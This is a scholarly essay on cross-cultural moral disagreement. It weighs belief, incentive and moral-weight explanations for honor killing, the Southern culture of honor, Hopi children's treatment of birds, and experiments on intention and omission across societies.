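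European duels fit this account badly, because the aristocrats who fought them had courts and fairly secure property. Thrasher and Handfield prefer an explanation by the economists Douglas Allen and Clyde Reed. Political careers depended on patronage, and patrons wanted to know whom they could trust. A man with good connections had enough to gain from a career to risk his life for it, while an outsider did not, so patrons could tell them apart by their willingness to duel. This would explain why gentlemen fought over trivial insults with inaccurate pistols, since the risk mattered more than the quarrel. Other duels seem designed to end disputes. Among the Kamano of New Guinea, according to *why we duel* in Works in Progress, the man who drew first blood normally won the disputed land or woman, and the loser conceded.

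### Killing a daughter as a signal

Thrasher and Handfield argue that a family that kills its own daughter is sending a message to families whose sons might marry the remaining daughters. Deterrence can't fully explain the killing. Frightening her sisters would only require that they know about it, but in most reported cases the killers wanted the neighbors to know as well.

Marriage in these societies is a major economic transaction, and divorce is difficult. People can see whether a man is rich, but a groom's family can't easily tell whether a woman is chaste. One daughter's scandal therefore lowers the marriage prospects of her sisters and cousins, about whom outsiders know little. Suppose a good marriage is worth 10 to a family whose other daughters are chaste, but only 6 to a family that expects another scandal, which may wreck the marriage later. If killing the disgraced daughter would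 secure the marriage at a loss of 8, the first family would gain 2 overall and the second would lose 2. Only the first would kill, so grooms could infer from the killing that its other daughters are chaste. If the loss were below 6, both families would kill and grooms would learn nothing from it, while above 10 neither would kill.

Thrasher and Handfield compare this with a professional association that publicly expels a corrupt member when it could have kept the matter quiet. They also cite the anthropologist Gideon Kressel, who argued that honor killings are more likely in socially mobile middle-class families than in families settled at the top or bottom. Families competing to rise have the most to gain from a better match.

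Honor killing can continue after it stops being useful as a signal. Suppose a groom's family gains 10 from a chaste bride, nothing from an unchaste one, and 5 from refusing the match. If only three brides in ten are chaste, the family refuses any bride without a signal of chastity, and signals that are hard to fake make some marriages possible. If seven in ten are chaste, it would accept a bride without a signal, because accepting is worth 7 on average. But once grooms have learned to expect a killing after a scandal, the first family that spares its daughter may still lose the match.

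The cost of 8 in this example falls on the family. It includes the daughter's loss of her life only to the extent that her relatives care about her. They have to lose something by killing her, since otherwise any family could send the signal, but the loss might be her labor, a marriage payment or the risk of prison. If they gave her interests the same weight as her sisters', it is hard to see how better marriages for the sisters could outweigh her life, unless disgrace threatened them with destitution or violence. So even if the incentive account is right about why families kill, a difference seems to remain in the daughter's moral standing, or in the weight her relatives give to life against rank.

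Parents don't always make the decision to kill. In 2026 Khalida Chandio, a 20-year-old in Sindh, was declared *kari* (a woman accused of dishonor), then taken from her home at night and shot. A video of her death circulated widely. Her mother told the Guardian, "We couldn't save her." A theory about what a family gains from signaling does not describe these parents, though it may describe other people in the clan.

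### Honor and chastity as ends

On the opposing account, the killers believe that a woman's chastity is good in itself and that a family without honor has lost something no marriage could replace. The marriage market is not their main concern. The signaling model can't refute this account, because its starting assumption is that grooms' families want chaste brides.

Thrasher and Handfield reply that a groom's family may want a chaste bride only because everybody else does. They draw on the political scientist Gerry Mackie's explanation of footbinding in China. In Mackie's account, parents believed that no one would marry a girl with unbound feet, so they bound their daughters' feet even though they did not at first want to damage them. When reformers persuaded enough families to change together, the custom collapsed quickly. The quick collapse is easier to explain if most parents had been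 going along with one another than if they had valued small feet for their own sake.

Handfield and Thrasher, in *Two of a Kind*, go further and classify norms of honor as a kind of morality, because honor and morality both help people trust one another and cooperate. Their classification is based on what the norms do for a society, but a man who lives by them need not have that purpose in mind. He may just find some things shameful, much as other people think lying is wrong without considering its effect on trade.

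How families handle secrets is a better guide to their motives. Some conceal a daughter's affair and never punish her publicly, as Thrasher and Handfield acknowledge. Those families seem to care more about their name than her chastity. A family that kills a daughter and convinces everyone that she killed herself has sent no signal, so it must have had another reason. The killings disguised as suicides in Swat might be evidence of this, but the families may have deceived only the police while the village knew. The Jerusalem Post's *14-year-old girl honor killed by father, uncle in Pakistan* describes a father who told police that gunmen had shot his daughter, after organizing her killing with his brother-in-law. He had an obvious reason to lie to the police, whatever he wanted his neighbors to think.

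### The American South

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen studied people who kept some of the attitudes of a culture of honor after the conditions that made those attitudes useful were gone. *As a Matter of Fact* (Doris and Stich, 2012) summarizes their research. Many early white settlers of the American South came from remote parts of Britain where people lived by herding, and they looked for similar country in America. By the late twentieth century, Southerners had police, and few kept herds.

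Nisbett and Cohen found that white men in the South were more likely than white men elsewhere to be involved in homicides that grew out of arguments, but no more likely to be involved in homicides during robberies and other felonies. Among Southern whites, homicide rates were higher in areas suited to herding than in areas suited to crops. In surveys, white Southerners were more likely than Northerners to call violence "extremely justified" after various affronts, and to say that a man who did not respond violently was "not much of a man".

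In one experiment, white male students from the North and South at the University of Michigan gave a saliva sample and then walked down a narrow corridor, where an assistant bumped into each of them and called him an "asshole". A second sample showed that testosterone and the stress hormone cortisol had risen sharply in the Southerners and changed much less in the Northerners. The Southerners were living in the North and had no herds to protect, so their reaction was not a response to a present need for deterrence. But the hormone changes don't show what the students thought was right, because a man may be furious at an insult and still think it would be wrong to hit anyone.

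Another experiment came closer to measuring judgments. The researchers wrote to hundreds of employers in the name of a hardworking 27-year-old from Michigan with one conviction. In some letters, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée and dared him to step outside. In others, he had stolen a vehicle when his family needed money. In the 112 replies the researchers assessed, Southern employers were significantly more helpful and sympathetic about the killing than Northern ones, but employers in both regions responded similarly to the theft. One Southern employer called the death "an unfortunate incident that shouldn't be held against you".

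This employer could not gain a reputation for toughness by writing kindly to a stranger, so his letter is better evidence of a value than an actual fight would be. The replies about theft make it unlikely that Southerners were just more polite. Still, he may have been making allowances for the pressure on a man challenged in public, without thinking that the fight was right.

Cao, Enke and colleagues (2025), in *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, tested the herding explanation worldwide. They matched records of how much 1,127 ethnic groups once depended on herding to about 7,000 present-day language groups, then compared groups within the same country. Groups whose ancestors had depended one standard deviation more on herding had about a tenth of a standard deviation more armed conflict between 1989 and 2016. The link hardly changed when they controlled for how much land people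 now use for herding, population density, night-time light and other conditions.

The timing of the violence also fits the deterrence model. Descendants of herders had more conflict than other people only after an earlier incident, and the difference was greatest in the first days and faded within weeks. In African data, herding ancestry was associated with conflicts reported as revenge but not with other conflicts. People in districts with more herding ancestors also said they were more willing to take revenge and punish unfairness. Since the study is correlational, some of the pattern may come from present conditions, such as police who rarely reach former herding areas. Night-time light is only a rough measure of whether a victim can get help.

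Inherited values alone can't explain the American evidence, either. In an earlier version of the paper, *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor* (2022), Cao and colleagues cite Pauline Grosjean's finding that the presence of former herders is associated with more homicides in the South but not in the North. Something about the South must have kept the tradition alive. Doris and Stich mention child-rearing, as well as permissive gun and self-defense laws that both reflect and reinforce the code. Revenge is also not unique to herders. In *Retaliatory Violence in Human Prehistory* (2011), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm describes lethal retaliation as widespread among foragers.

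### Would Southerners and Northerners agree if they knew everything?

John Doris, Stephen Stich and Alexandra Plakias think this disagreement might well survive full information. They argue against moral realists who expect people to converge on objective moral truths once they correct their errors. Such realists have to explain lasting disagreements as the result of bias, ignorance or faulty reasoning, and Doris and Stich argue that none of these explains the Southern case.

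Bias doesn't seem to explain the Southerners' view, because they need not make exceptions for themselves. A Southerner can grant every man the same right to answer an insult, and the employers sympathized with a stranger from another state. The two sides don't seem to disagree about the facts either. Both would agree that the dead man had slept with the applicant's fiancée and that "asshole" is an insult. Doris and Stich also know of no evidence that Southerners have a cognitive impairment that makes them reason badly, and a critic can't treat their views on honor as proof of one without begging the question. They allow that some Southerners might change their minds if they vividly grasped how much violence the code causes. Others might answer that honor is worth that violence.

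Their list of facts omits what happens to a man who lets an insult pass. Suppose a Southerner and a Northerner mind being bullied equally, but the Southerner thinks backing down will invite it 60 percent of the time and the Northerner thinks 10 percent. They could disagree about whether the man should fight without differing in values. Each might be right about his own town, in which case their circumstances differ. The survey answers are harder to explain this way, because "not much of a man" is a judgment of worth, not a prediction. But the surveys and letters did not hold constant what people expected to follow from backing down, so they can't show how much of the regional difference would remain if those expectations were the same.

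Simon Fitzpatrick raised a different objection in 2014. Some realists think people should compare their judgments and principles and revise them until they fit together, and they count a failure to do this as an error in its own right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nisbett and Cohen's evidence arguably isn't enough to show that the disagreement would survive such reflection. The objection is fair, since nobody asked the employers to defend their replies or reconcile them with their other beliefs. But it is difficult to test, because philosophers disagree about what such reflection requires and it is hard to establish whether anyone has done it competently.

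In a 2010 paper, Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser also doubted that research on the culture of honor could settle the question. They thought it more promising to ask whether people in different cultures see the same distinctions as morally important, such as the one between harming someone and letting harm happen. Doris and his colleagues call their own conclusion tentative. The Southern evidence makes it plausible that Southerners give honor more weight relative to life than Northerners do, but it doesn't suggest that Northerners don't care about honor or that Southerners don't care about life.

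### Attitudes in Amman and killings among migrants

Manuel Eisner and Lana Ghuneim surveyed 856 ninth graders, with an average age of about 15, at 14 schools in Amman, Jordan, about killing women for honor. The questionnaire described situations and asked whether killing would be justified. The University of Cambridge reports that 33.4 percent of the students agreed with honor killing in at least some of the situations, and that 46.1 percent of boys and 22.1 percent of girls agreed in two or more. The abstract of *Honor Killing Attitudes Amongst Adolescents in Amman, Jordan* gives figures of about 40 percent for boys and 20 percent for girls.

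The students could not confer while they answered, which reduced the social pressure on them. Support for honor killing was higher among those who believed in the importance of female chastity, held patriarchal views, or found excuses for aggression more generally. The intensity of their religious belief made no difference. These results somewhat favor the view that people value chastity itself, but a student may value chastity because a scandal would harm his sisters. Support was also strongly linked to education. It was 61 percent among students from the least educated homes and 21.1 percent where at least one family member had a degree. This link is similarly ambiguous. Education may change what people value, but it also gives a family ways to rise socially other than a good marriage.

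Jordan has courts and police, so the survey shows that approval can persist under a working state. Killings among migrants to Europe and North America are a harder test for the incentive account, since the killers risk long prison sentences. In 2006 relatives of Banaz Mahmod, a 20-year-old Londoner who had left her husband, had her killed, although she had gone to the police several times. A British court sentenced her father to life in prison. It is hard to believe that he would have risked that sentence just to improve his other daughters' marriage prospects, though he may not have expected to be caught.

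As with immigrants' preference for sons, the family may still face some of the incentives it had before emigrating. Thrasher and Handfield point out that relatives and clans can now keep in touch across the world, so news of a scandal in London can reach the village the family came from. Access to the police may not help much if a family loses standing by calling them. *Book Review*, an essay on the book *Why Honor Matters*, describes turning to law enforcement as widely shameful in honor cultures.

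A few killings reveal little about what most migrants think, because even if nearly all of them rejected honor killing, a few families could still commit it. Wider crime figures don't settle the matter either. According to *UK Reports Second Consecutive 7 Percent Increase in 'Honor'-Based Abuse Offenses* (Camp, 2026), recorded offenses have risen by 7 percent two years in a row. But honor-based abuse covers much more than killing, and recorded offenses can rise because more victims come forward.

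### How such practices end

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah found that people had known the moral arguments against dueling, footbinding and the Atlantic slave trade long before they gave up the practices. Dueling was against the law and Church teaching in 1829, when the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought the Earl of Winchilsea over an insult. A few decades later, after men of lower rank had taken up dueling and newspapers had mocked it, British gentlemen thought it absurd. Chinese reformers came to see bound feet as a disgrace to the nation in the eyes of foreigners.

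On Appiah's account, people still valued honor but changed their view of what earned it. This changed the incentives of a gentleman deciding whether to issue a challenge, because a duel that would once have protected his name would now make him look ridiculous. But the people who laughed at him had changed too, and incentives can't fully explain that change unless each of them was only following the rest. Allen and Reed's theory offers a practical reason for it. Once officials won their posts by merit instead of patronage, a duel no longer proved anything an employer wanted to know. Neither explanation requires people to have become more concerned about the men who died.

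Appiah hoped that honor killing could end in the same way, if families came to be shamed by the killing rather than the affair. That would save lives even if relatives valued daughters no more than before, since a man who spares his sister to avoid ridicule is still protecting his own reputation. Observers would need other evidence, such as how he treats her in private, to know whether her standing had improved.

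Pakistan has tried to change the incentives by law. Its murder law had let a victim's heirs pardon the killer, and in an honor killing the heirs are usually the killer's relatives too. In 2016, after the brother of the social media star Qandeel Baloch killed her, parliament required life imprisonment for honor killings even when the family forgives. But prosecutors still have to prove that honor was the motive. In a report by the Pakistani newspaper The Friday Times, relayed by IANS, the advocate Samreen Hakeem says that only the ordinary murder section applies when relatives don't give the police full evidence, and that relatives still settle with the accused.

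Convictions remain rare. In figures reported by the Lokmat Times, the province of Balochistan had 32 honor killings and one conviction, and Sindh had no convictions. The law does sometimes work, since the father who blamed gunmen for his daughter's death received a life sentence, as did her uncle. The national counts don't show the law's effect. The rise from 405 killings in 2024 to 470 in 2025 could come from more killing or better recording, and we can't tell from either figure what would have happened without the law. Until 2001 Jordan's penal code exempted a man who killed his wife or a close female relative on catching her in adultery, and in 2009 the country set up a special court for honor crimes. The effect of these reforms is equally hard to assess because Eisner and Ghuneim had no earlier survey for comparison.

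In the signaling model, weak enforcement could even backfire. If a family's loss from a killing is 5, any family can bear it and grooms learn nothing from it. A penalty that raises the loss to 7 makes the signal convincing, and only one that raises it above 10 makes killing pointless. Thrasher and Handfield would rather reduce the demand for proof of chastity, for instance by restricting virginity tests. If fewer secrets came out before a wedding, families with something to hide would gain almost as much from a killing as other families, so a killing would prove little.

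Public opinion in Pakistan may be moving partly in the direction Appiah hoped for. In July 2025 a video of an alleged honor killing in Balochistan caused national outrage, and police filed a case against nearly two dozen people, including a tribal chief who had allegedly ordered it.

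## Cases where the facts are held fixed: Hopi treatment of animals and later experiments

The letters from Southern employers left open whether an unstated belief explained part of their sympathy for the killer. Some forty years earlier, the American philosopher Richard Brandt had tried to rule out this kind of explanation in his fieldwork among the Hopi, a people of the American Southwest. He found a practice that they and white Americans judged differently, and asked the Hopi about beliefs that might explain the difference. He published the results in *Hopi Ethics* (1954).

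### Hopi children and their birds

Hopi children caught birds and other small animals and kept them as pets, playing so roughly that they broke the animals' bones and eventually killed them. One informant told Brandt that the birds sometimes got tired and died, and that nobody objected. Caven's doctoral thesis, *Moral Disagreement* (2015), recounts that Brandt asked the village elders whether they knew about this. The elders knew, saw nothing wrong with it, and were puzzled by his concern.

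Brandt wanted to know whether this disagreement was fundamental. The encyclopedia entry *Ethical Relativism* calls a disagreement fundamental if it would remain even if both sides agreed perfectly about the thing being judged. Brandt therefore asked the Hopi whether animals could feel pain, whether animals would be rewarded in the afterlife for entertaining people, and whether anything else justified the treatment. He found no belief that justified it, and concluded that there was a "basic difference of attitude" and that "groups do sometimes make divergent appraisals when they have identical beliefs about the objects".

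If Brandt was right, a Hopi elder and an American reader agreed that the play hurt the bird and that the child enjoyed it. They differed over how much the bird's pain counted against the child's fun. Caven sees nothing in the Hopi's living conditions that would make an animal's suffering matter less. Self-interest is also a poor explanation, since the elders gained little from the practice beyond keeping the children busy, which they could have done in other ways.

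Brandt remained cautious about such claims. In *Ethical Theory* (1959), he wrote that anthropologists had not given "an adequate account of a single case" of ultimate disagreement in ethical principle. Caven takes him to mean the work done before his own, but the remark is still striking five years after the Hopi book. Brandt required that the two sides know the same facts, reason equally well, be equally impartial and live in relevantly similar conditions. His interviews are good evidence about whether the two sides knew the same facts. They are weaker evidence about whether the elders had ever vividly imagined what the bird went through, which might have changed their minds without teaching them any new fact.

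Brandt looked for a belief that made the Hopi tolerant, but the disagreement could also have come from a belief that made Americans strict. Many people who stop a child from tormenting a bird do so partly because they expect a cruel child to become a cruel adult. One could test this by asking Americans to assume that rough play with a bird has no effect on a child's character. Most would probably still object, because the bird would suffer just as much.

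### What an outsider can establish

In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams criticized Brandt's conclusion, drawing on Duncker and Asch's argument about the meaning of an act. She argued that no matter how many questions outsiders ask, they can never be certain that the other group gives the act the same "situational meaning" as they do. The elders and Brandt's readers might therefore have been judging different acts.

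Hopi religion gives grounds for this worry. Penn Museum's *Birds Feathers and Hopi Ceremonialism* explains that the Hopi acquire religious knowledge through successive stages of initiation. Only the elders of the clan that owns a ceremony, and the priests who perform it, fully know what it means. An outsider who asked about birds could have missed a belief that his informants did not know or would not share. But the beliefs that outsiders do know about seem to be reasons against hurting animals. Todd (2002), in *The Hopi Environmental Ethos*, notes that Hopi clans claim animals such as the bear and the badger as kin. One would expect people who regard animals as relatives to mind more when a child breaks an animal's bones.

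Caven replies to Moody-Adams that people from different cultures understand one another well enough to trade and negotiate, and that trained ethnographers are generally confident that they can recognize a difference in values. Another philosopher, Jesse Prinz, argues that if cultures can differ in their understanding of the world as much as Moody-Adams supposes, it would be strange if values were the one thing that didn't vary. These replies show that the mere possibility that Brandt misunderstood the Hopi is little reason to think he did, though neither proves that he understood them correctly.

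Moody-Adams's definition of situational meaning raises a further difficulty. It includes beliefs about what an act causes and "affective associations", the feelings that go with the act. Suppose an American feels sick when a bird's wing snaps and a Hopi elder feels nothing. By this definition the act has a different meaning for each of them, so they don't disagree about the same act. But the elder's lack of feeling for the bird is much of what Brandt meant by a difference of attitude, so the definition only renames that difference. If meaning covers beliefs alone, the objection becomes an ordinary hypothesis, which someone could support by finding a relevant belief that the two don't share. In Caven's account, Moody-Adams does not identify one.

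Moody-Adams's second objection is better. Brandt assumed that his readers would be appalled and that their reaction represented the West. She points out that Western parents also give pets to children who can't look after them, and that the animals often suffer or die. Brandt mentioned letters to the New York Times about cruelty in slaughterhouses, but many other Westerners are unmoved by that cruelty. He also spoke to only a few Hopi, so others may have disapproved of the children's games.

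Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, considers this kind of point irrelevant to the philosophical debate over moral truth, because disagreement between individuals, rather than whole cultures, is enough for that debate. In moral history, however, it matters how common a view was, and Brandt had no survey of either side. The comparison with slaughterhouses also makes the difference look smaller. A shopper who buys the cheapest chicken and an elder who ignores a dying bird both treat an animal's pain as less important than a modest human pleasure, and the only difference may be that the shopper sees less of the pain.

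### Supposing the other side's facts

Interviewers can find out whether people's beliefs differ, and experimenters can ask people to assume different beliefs for the sake of argument. Psychologists who study children also separate differences in what people believe from differences in how they weigh it. Dixon and Moore (1990), in *The Development of Perspective Taking*, call these information and weighting.

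*Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (Wainryb, 1991) applied this distinction to people who disagreed with one another. Wainryb asked them to judge acts such as a father spanking his son, and to say what they believed about the relevant facts, such as whether children learn from being hit. They then judged the act again while assuming the opposite belief. Their judgments generally changed with the assumption, which suggests that their disagreement over whether parents may hit children was largely about whether children learn from it.

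This method can also measure how much disagreement remains when the facts are held fixed. Suppose 40 people oppose spanking and believe that it teaches nothing. An experimenter asks them to assume that it works, and 30 of them now approve. The other 10 still object, so that belief can't be their only reason. They may give more weight to the child's pain than the people who approve, or they may hold that hitting a child is wrong whatever it achieves.

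Wainryb could ask people for their judgments under different factual assumptions, whereas Lewis could only guess how his contemporaries would judge witches if they believed in them. But most people already know that the facts about spanking are disputed, so they are likely to have a judgment ready for either assumption. Supposing something is also different from believing it. A person asked to suppose that spanking works may still believe that it makes children afraid of their parents, and that belief could look like a difference in values. Wainryb's results show that factual beliefs can produce moral disagreement between people with similar values, but they can't show how much of the disagreement between distant societies has this cause.

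### Killing and letting die in Chiapas

People in industrial societies usually judge it worse for a doctor to give a patient a lethal dose than to withhold a drug that would save the patient's life. Psychologists call this tendency to judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful omissions *omission bias*. *Mayan morality* (Abarbanell and Hauser, 2010) examined whether the bias is universal by presenting moral dilemmas, translated into the Mayan language Tseltal, to farmers in the highlands of Chiapas, Mexico.

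Like people elsewhere, the farmers thought it worse to harm someone as a means to a greater good than to cause the same harm as a side effect. But unlike a more educated and less rural Maya group, they did not judge harmful acts to be worse than harmful omissions. Further questions suggested that the farmers had understood the stories and saw a person who acts as more of a cause of the harm than a person who stands by, so the missing distinction was in their moral judgment rather than in their beliefs about causation.

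According to The Psychologist, Abarbanell and Hauser suspected that the explanation lay in the villagers' "highly intertwined social relations and their associated obligations". In a village where everyone depends on everyone else, a man who watches a neighbor die has broken a duty to that neighbor. Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron had found that participants in their research showed omission bias when judging strangers but not when judging friends. If the farmers imagined the people in the stories as neighbors, they may have judged them as those participants judged friends. The difference would then come from an unstated assumption about who the characters were.

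A fairer comparison would tell both groups that the characters were strangers. If the farmers still judged letting a stranger die to be as bad as killing one, they would probably be giving more weight to the duty to help. Both explanations also fit the contrast with the less rural Maya. People who have gone to school and live among strangers may be more used to imagining strangers in a story, or they may have come to think that they owe less to the people around them.

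The nearest follow-up, *Small-scale utilitarianism*, used trolley problems, in which people decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Members of a horticulturalist community in Nicaragua accepted the sacrifice at high rates. That result concerns a different choice, so it doesn't confirm or refute the finding about omissions, but it is another reason not to treat the usual Western answers as the human norm.

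### Accidents in ten societies

Western law distinguishes murder from accidental killing, and people in Western countries generally think an accident is less wrong. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested whether people elsewhere agree. They interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Himba herders in Namibia, and villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

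Each person heard four short stories, each about a man who did one of four things: hit someone, took another person's bag, poisoned a well or ate forbidden food. In some versions he did it on purpose and in others by accident. Other versions did not state his intention but gave him a reason to do it or a reason not to. Participants rated on a five-point scale how bad the act was, how much he deserved punishment, and what others would think of him.

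Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgment one point harsher were about 5 times as high when there was an intention or a motive. They were 20 times as high for theft and 7 times as high for poisoning, but only 1.5 times as high for the food taboo. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It was not significant overall among the Himba and the Yasawans, and the Hadza also made little or no allowance for accidents in the theft and poisoning stories.

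The statistical model gives a rough estimate of how much the societies differed. Intention would multiply the odds by about 3 in a society one standard deviation below the average, and by about 8 in a society one standard deviation above it. That difference is substantial, but all the societies except those at the low end of the range cared about intentions to some degree.

A second set of stories varied the man's reason for hitting someone. In all ten societies, people judged him less harshly if he was defending himself or had to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. In Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, people also judged him much less harshly if he was insane or wrongly thought he was breaking up a fight, but these reasons made no difference to the Yasawans. No society excused a man who sincerely believed that hitting weak people was good for them. Barrett and colleagues concluded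 that people everywhere consider reasons for action to some extent, but that the reasons they consider, and the offenses for which they consider them, vary.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that the answers were comparable. In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, he pointed out that the Yasawans had given nearly the same mild rating to every act in the first set of stories. Perhaps they thought it was polite to point to the middle of the scale. The theft story also involved strangers, whereas Yasawans nearly all know one another and find it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from fellow villagers. Barrett replied that "some, much, or all of the variance" might come from how people interpreted the stories. But politeness can't be the whole explanation, because the same islanders distinguished self-defense from other reasons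 for hitting someone.

Another possibility is that people disagreed about how careful the man should have been. Barrett told Scientific American that respondents accepted that the harm was accidental but said "it's your responsibility to be vigilant" when an act could do so much damage. Barrett and Saxe (2021) suggest in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* that people who rely on scarce water may think it dangerous to put anything into a shared well.

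Suppose a man empties a container into a well without checking it first. Checking takes 1 unit of effort, and one unchecked container in a thousand holds poison. In a town with other sources of water, poisoning the well does 200 units of harm, so checking prevents an expected 0.2 units and skipping it is excusable. In a village with only one well, the harm is 5,000 units, so checking prevents an expected 5 and the man should have done it. An observer who blames people for skipping worthwhile precautions will excuse him in the town and condemn him in the village, while holding the same values in both places.

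This explanation works less well for theft. A man who picks up the wrong bag endangers nobody, yet societies differed more over the theft story than over any other. Perhaps villagers who know one another's belongings find the mistake hard to believe. If not, they may think the owner's loss matters more than the taker's innocence, which would be a difference in moral weight.

Ethnographies can also make the difference look larger than it is. Barrett and Saxe cite a review by Curtin and colleagues, who found that 16 of 38 societies had rules that imposed the same penalty or compensation for a harm, usually a death, whether or not it was intended. But a family that pays for an accidental death is not necessarily admitting that its member did wrong. American companies also pay for accidents, and Americans without legal training think they should. This objection is weaker against the ten-society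 results, because participants rated how bad the act was as well as the punishment, and the two ratings were correlated.

In Madagascar, a factual belief explains why people seem to ignore intentions when they respond to incest. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that the Malagasy expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. The whole community must then repair the damage through a ritual. They readily distinguish accidents from deliberate wrongs when someone kills a neighbor's chicken, and Astuti and Bloch argue that they understand the difference in cases of incest too. They require the ritual because they fear failed crops and dead children, much as a health officer may quarantine a sick traveler without blaming him.

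Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) report in *Mental states* that in newer experiments, intentions mattered as much for disgusting acts as for harmful ones when researchers gave participants equally clear information about them. This was true even in Iran, where purity is an important moral concern. These results do not support the view, common among psychologists, that intentions matter less for taboos about food and sex in general, as the small effect in the food story suggests. Some of the earlier difference may have come from the way researchers wrote the stories.

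### Whether other minds can be known

Yasawans, like many other Pacific peoples, say that nobody can truly know what another person is thinking. Anthropologists call this idea *opacity of mind*. It could explain why Yasawans make little allowance for accidents, since nobody can check a man's claim that he meant no harm. The Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea hold a similar view and, Barrett and Saxe note, remind one another of it during legal disputes. Ku Waru parents and children also talk about lying and deceit more often than North American ones do. The Ku Waru seem to take intentions seriously and to distrust what people say about their own.

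McNamara, Willard and colleagues compared 151 Yasawans with 219 Indo-Fijians and 561 Canadians and Americans in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*. The Indo-Fijians, whose ancestors came from India, live under the same government as the Yasawans and also depend heavily on their relatives, but unlike the Yasawans they have no rule against discussing other people's thoughts. Participants heard about accidents, in which a person means well but does harm, and failed attempts, in which a person means harm but does none. Yasawans judged the accidents more harshly than the failed attempts, and they gave outcomes more weight than either other group did. Since the Indo-Fijians also depend on their relatives, that dependence can't fully explain the difference.

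In a second experiment, with new participants, McNamara and colleagues first asked people to think about either God's thoughts or God's actions. After thinking about God's thoughts, Yasawans judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents, reversing the earlier pattern. A short exercise is unlikely to have given them a new fundamental value. They probably already thought that bad intentions were wrong, and the exercise made them pay attention to intentions they would not normally consider. The Ku Waru say that only God can know why someone did wrong. If Yasawans think so too, the exercise may also have removed a practical obstacle by reminding them of a judge who knows people's intentions.

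However, opacity of mind is partly a rule of conduct. McNamara and colleagues report that Yasawans consider a person's thoughts private and improper to discuss. Someone who thinks it rude to speculate about a neighbor's motives may avoid doing so even when a story states them plainly, because they value privacy or the relationships that gossip could damage. The second experiment can't separate the effect of these values from that of the belief that motives are unknowable, because thinking about God's mind might make both seem less relevant.

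Kupfer and colleagues conclude that people everywhere share the same moral psychology and that local conditions adjust it. For example, people pay more attention to intentions when they are free to choose whom they deal with, because intentions help them predict who will be a good partner. This may well be how the differences arose. But people who share a moral psychology can still give different weights to the same intention, and explaining why the weights differ does not show that they are really the same.

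### Convicting an innocent man to prevent a riot

In an experiment Caven describes, Kaiping Peng, John Doris, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich stated the facts in a story and then checked whether participants agreed about its consequences. They presented the story to Americans of mostly European descent and to Chinese people living in China. In the story, an unidentified member of an ethnic minority has committed a murder. The police chief and the judge know that unless they punish someone quickly, rioters will attack the minority, destroying property and injuring and killing people. The two officials convict and imprison Mr. Smith, a member of the minority whom they know to be innocent.

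Most of the Americans thought the officials had acted wrongly and deserved punishment. The Chinese participants were significantly more likely to say that the officials had not done wrong and that the potential rioters were mainly responsible for what happened to Mr. Smith. The two groups gave similar answers when Peng and his colleagues asked whether Mr. Smith would suffer in prison and whether the riots would hurt members of the minority. Caven infers that the Chinese participants generally put a stable community ahead of justice for one man, while the Americans did the reverse.

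This is better evidence for a difference in weight than the results about accidents, because the story specified the harm and the participants agreed about who would suffer. But the participants could still have differed in their unstated beliefs. An American who has read about wrongful convictions may doubt that the police chief could be so sure of a riot, or may expect the truth to come out and cause a worse one. Someone who trusts officials more would find it easier to accept the story as told. Peng and his colleagues could have tested this by asking participants how likely they thought each outcome was and comparing only those who gave the same estimates.

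Some Americans approved of convicting Mr. Smith and some Chinese participants condemned it, so both views were present in both countries. The Chinese participants who approved also expected him to suffer, and nothing suggests they thought his suffering was unimportant. They seem to have thought preventing the riot mattered more. Azo, the medieval lawyer who would rather free the guilty than punish the innocent, would have sided with most of the Americans.

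The Hopi case is the best candidate for a difference in moral standing. Brandt's sample was small and his picture of Western opinion was too simple, but he looked for beliefs that could have explained the elders' indifference and found none. His evidence still doesn't show whether the elders gave the bird little moral weight or none. They could have settled this by saying whether they would object to a child hurting a bird without even enjoying it.

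## What the five cases share and where they differ

The table rates how far each explanation accounts for the gap between the people in a case and a modern critic. The entries are judgments based on the evidence, not measurements.

| Case | Belief | Circumstances | Incentives | Moral standing | Weight | Residual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infanticide among foragers | Some: unlucky twins, spirits that arrive late | Large: too little milk, nobody to take the baby | Some: a husband who may leave | Low for newborns and orphans | Number of survivors ahead of a ban on killing | Moderate, of unknown size |
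| Trial by ordeal | Large: God reveals guilt | Some: few jails, little evidence | Some: pressure to settle or confess | Lower for the unfree | Deterrence ahead of harm to convicts | Small for the trial, larger for the penalties |
| Killing witches | Large: witches exist and kill | Some: failed harvests, weak courts | Large: rival churches, little risk of punishment | Perhaps low for old women | Safety ahead of the risk to innocent people | Moderate, mostly in the unfair trials and cruel executions |
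| Honor killing | Small | Some: police who are far away or don't help | Large: marriage prospects, disgrace | Low for daughters | Honor ahead of life | Large |
| Hopi children's birds | None found | None found | Little | Low for birds | A child's fun ahead of an animal's pain | Clear, but perhaps small beside modern slaughterhouses |

Safe milk and adoption would have removed most of the reasons foragers gave for killing newborns, but not their reasons for killing orphans. A judge who stopped believing that God revealed guilt through ordeals would have had no reason to order one, though he might still have cut off a thief's foot. Nobody hunts witches without believing in them, but most believers never kill anyone, so something else must determine when they do. A family that kills a daughter for honor may have its facts right, so the remaining explanations are the pressure on the family and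 the low value it places on her life. Brandt looked for a belief that would excuse the games Hopi children played with birds and found none, so the most likely explanation is the birds' low moral standing.

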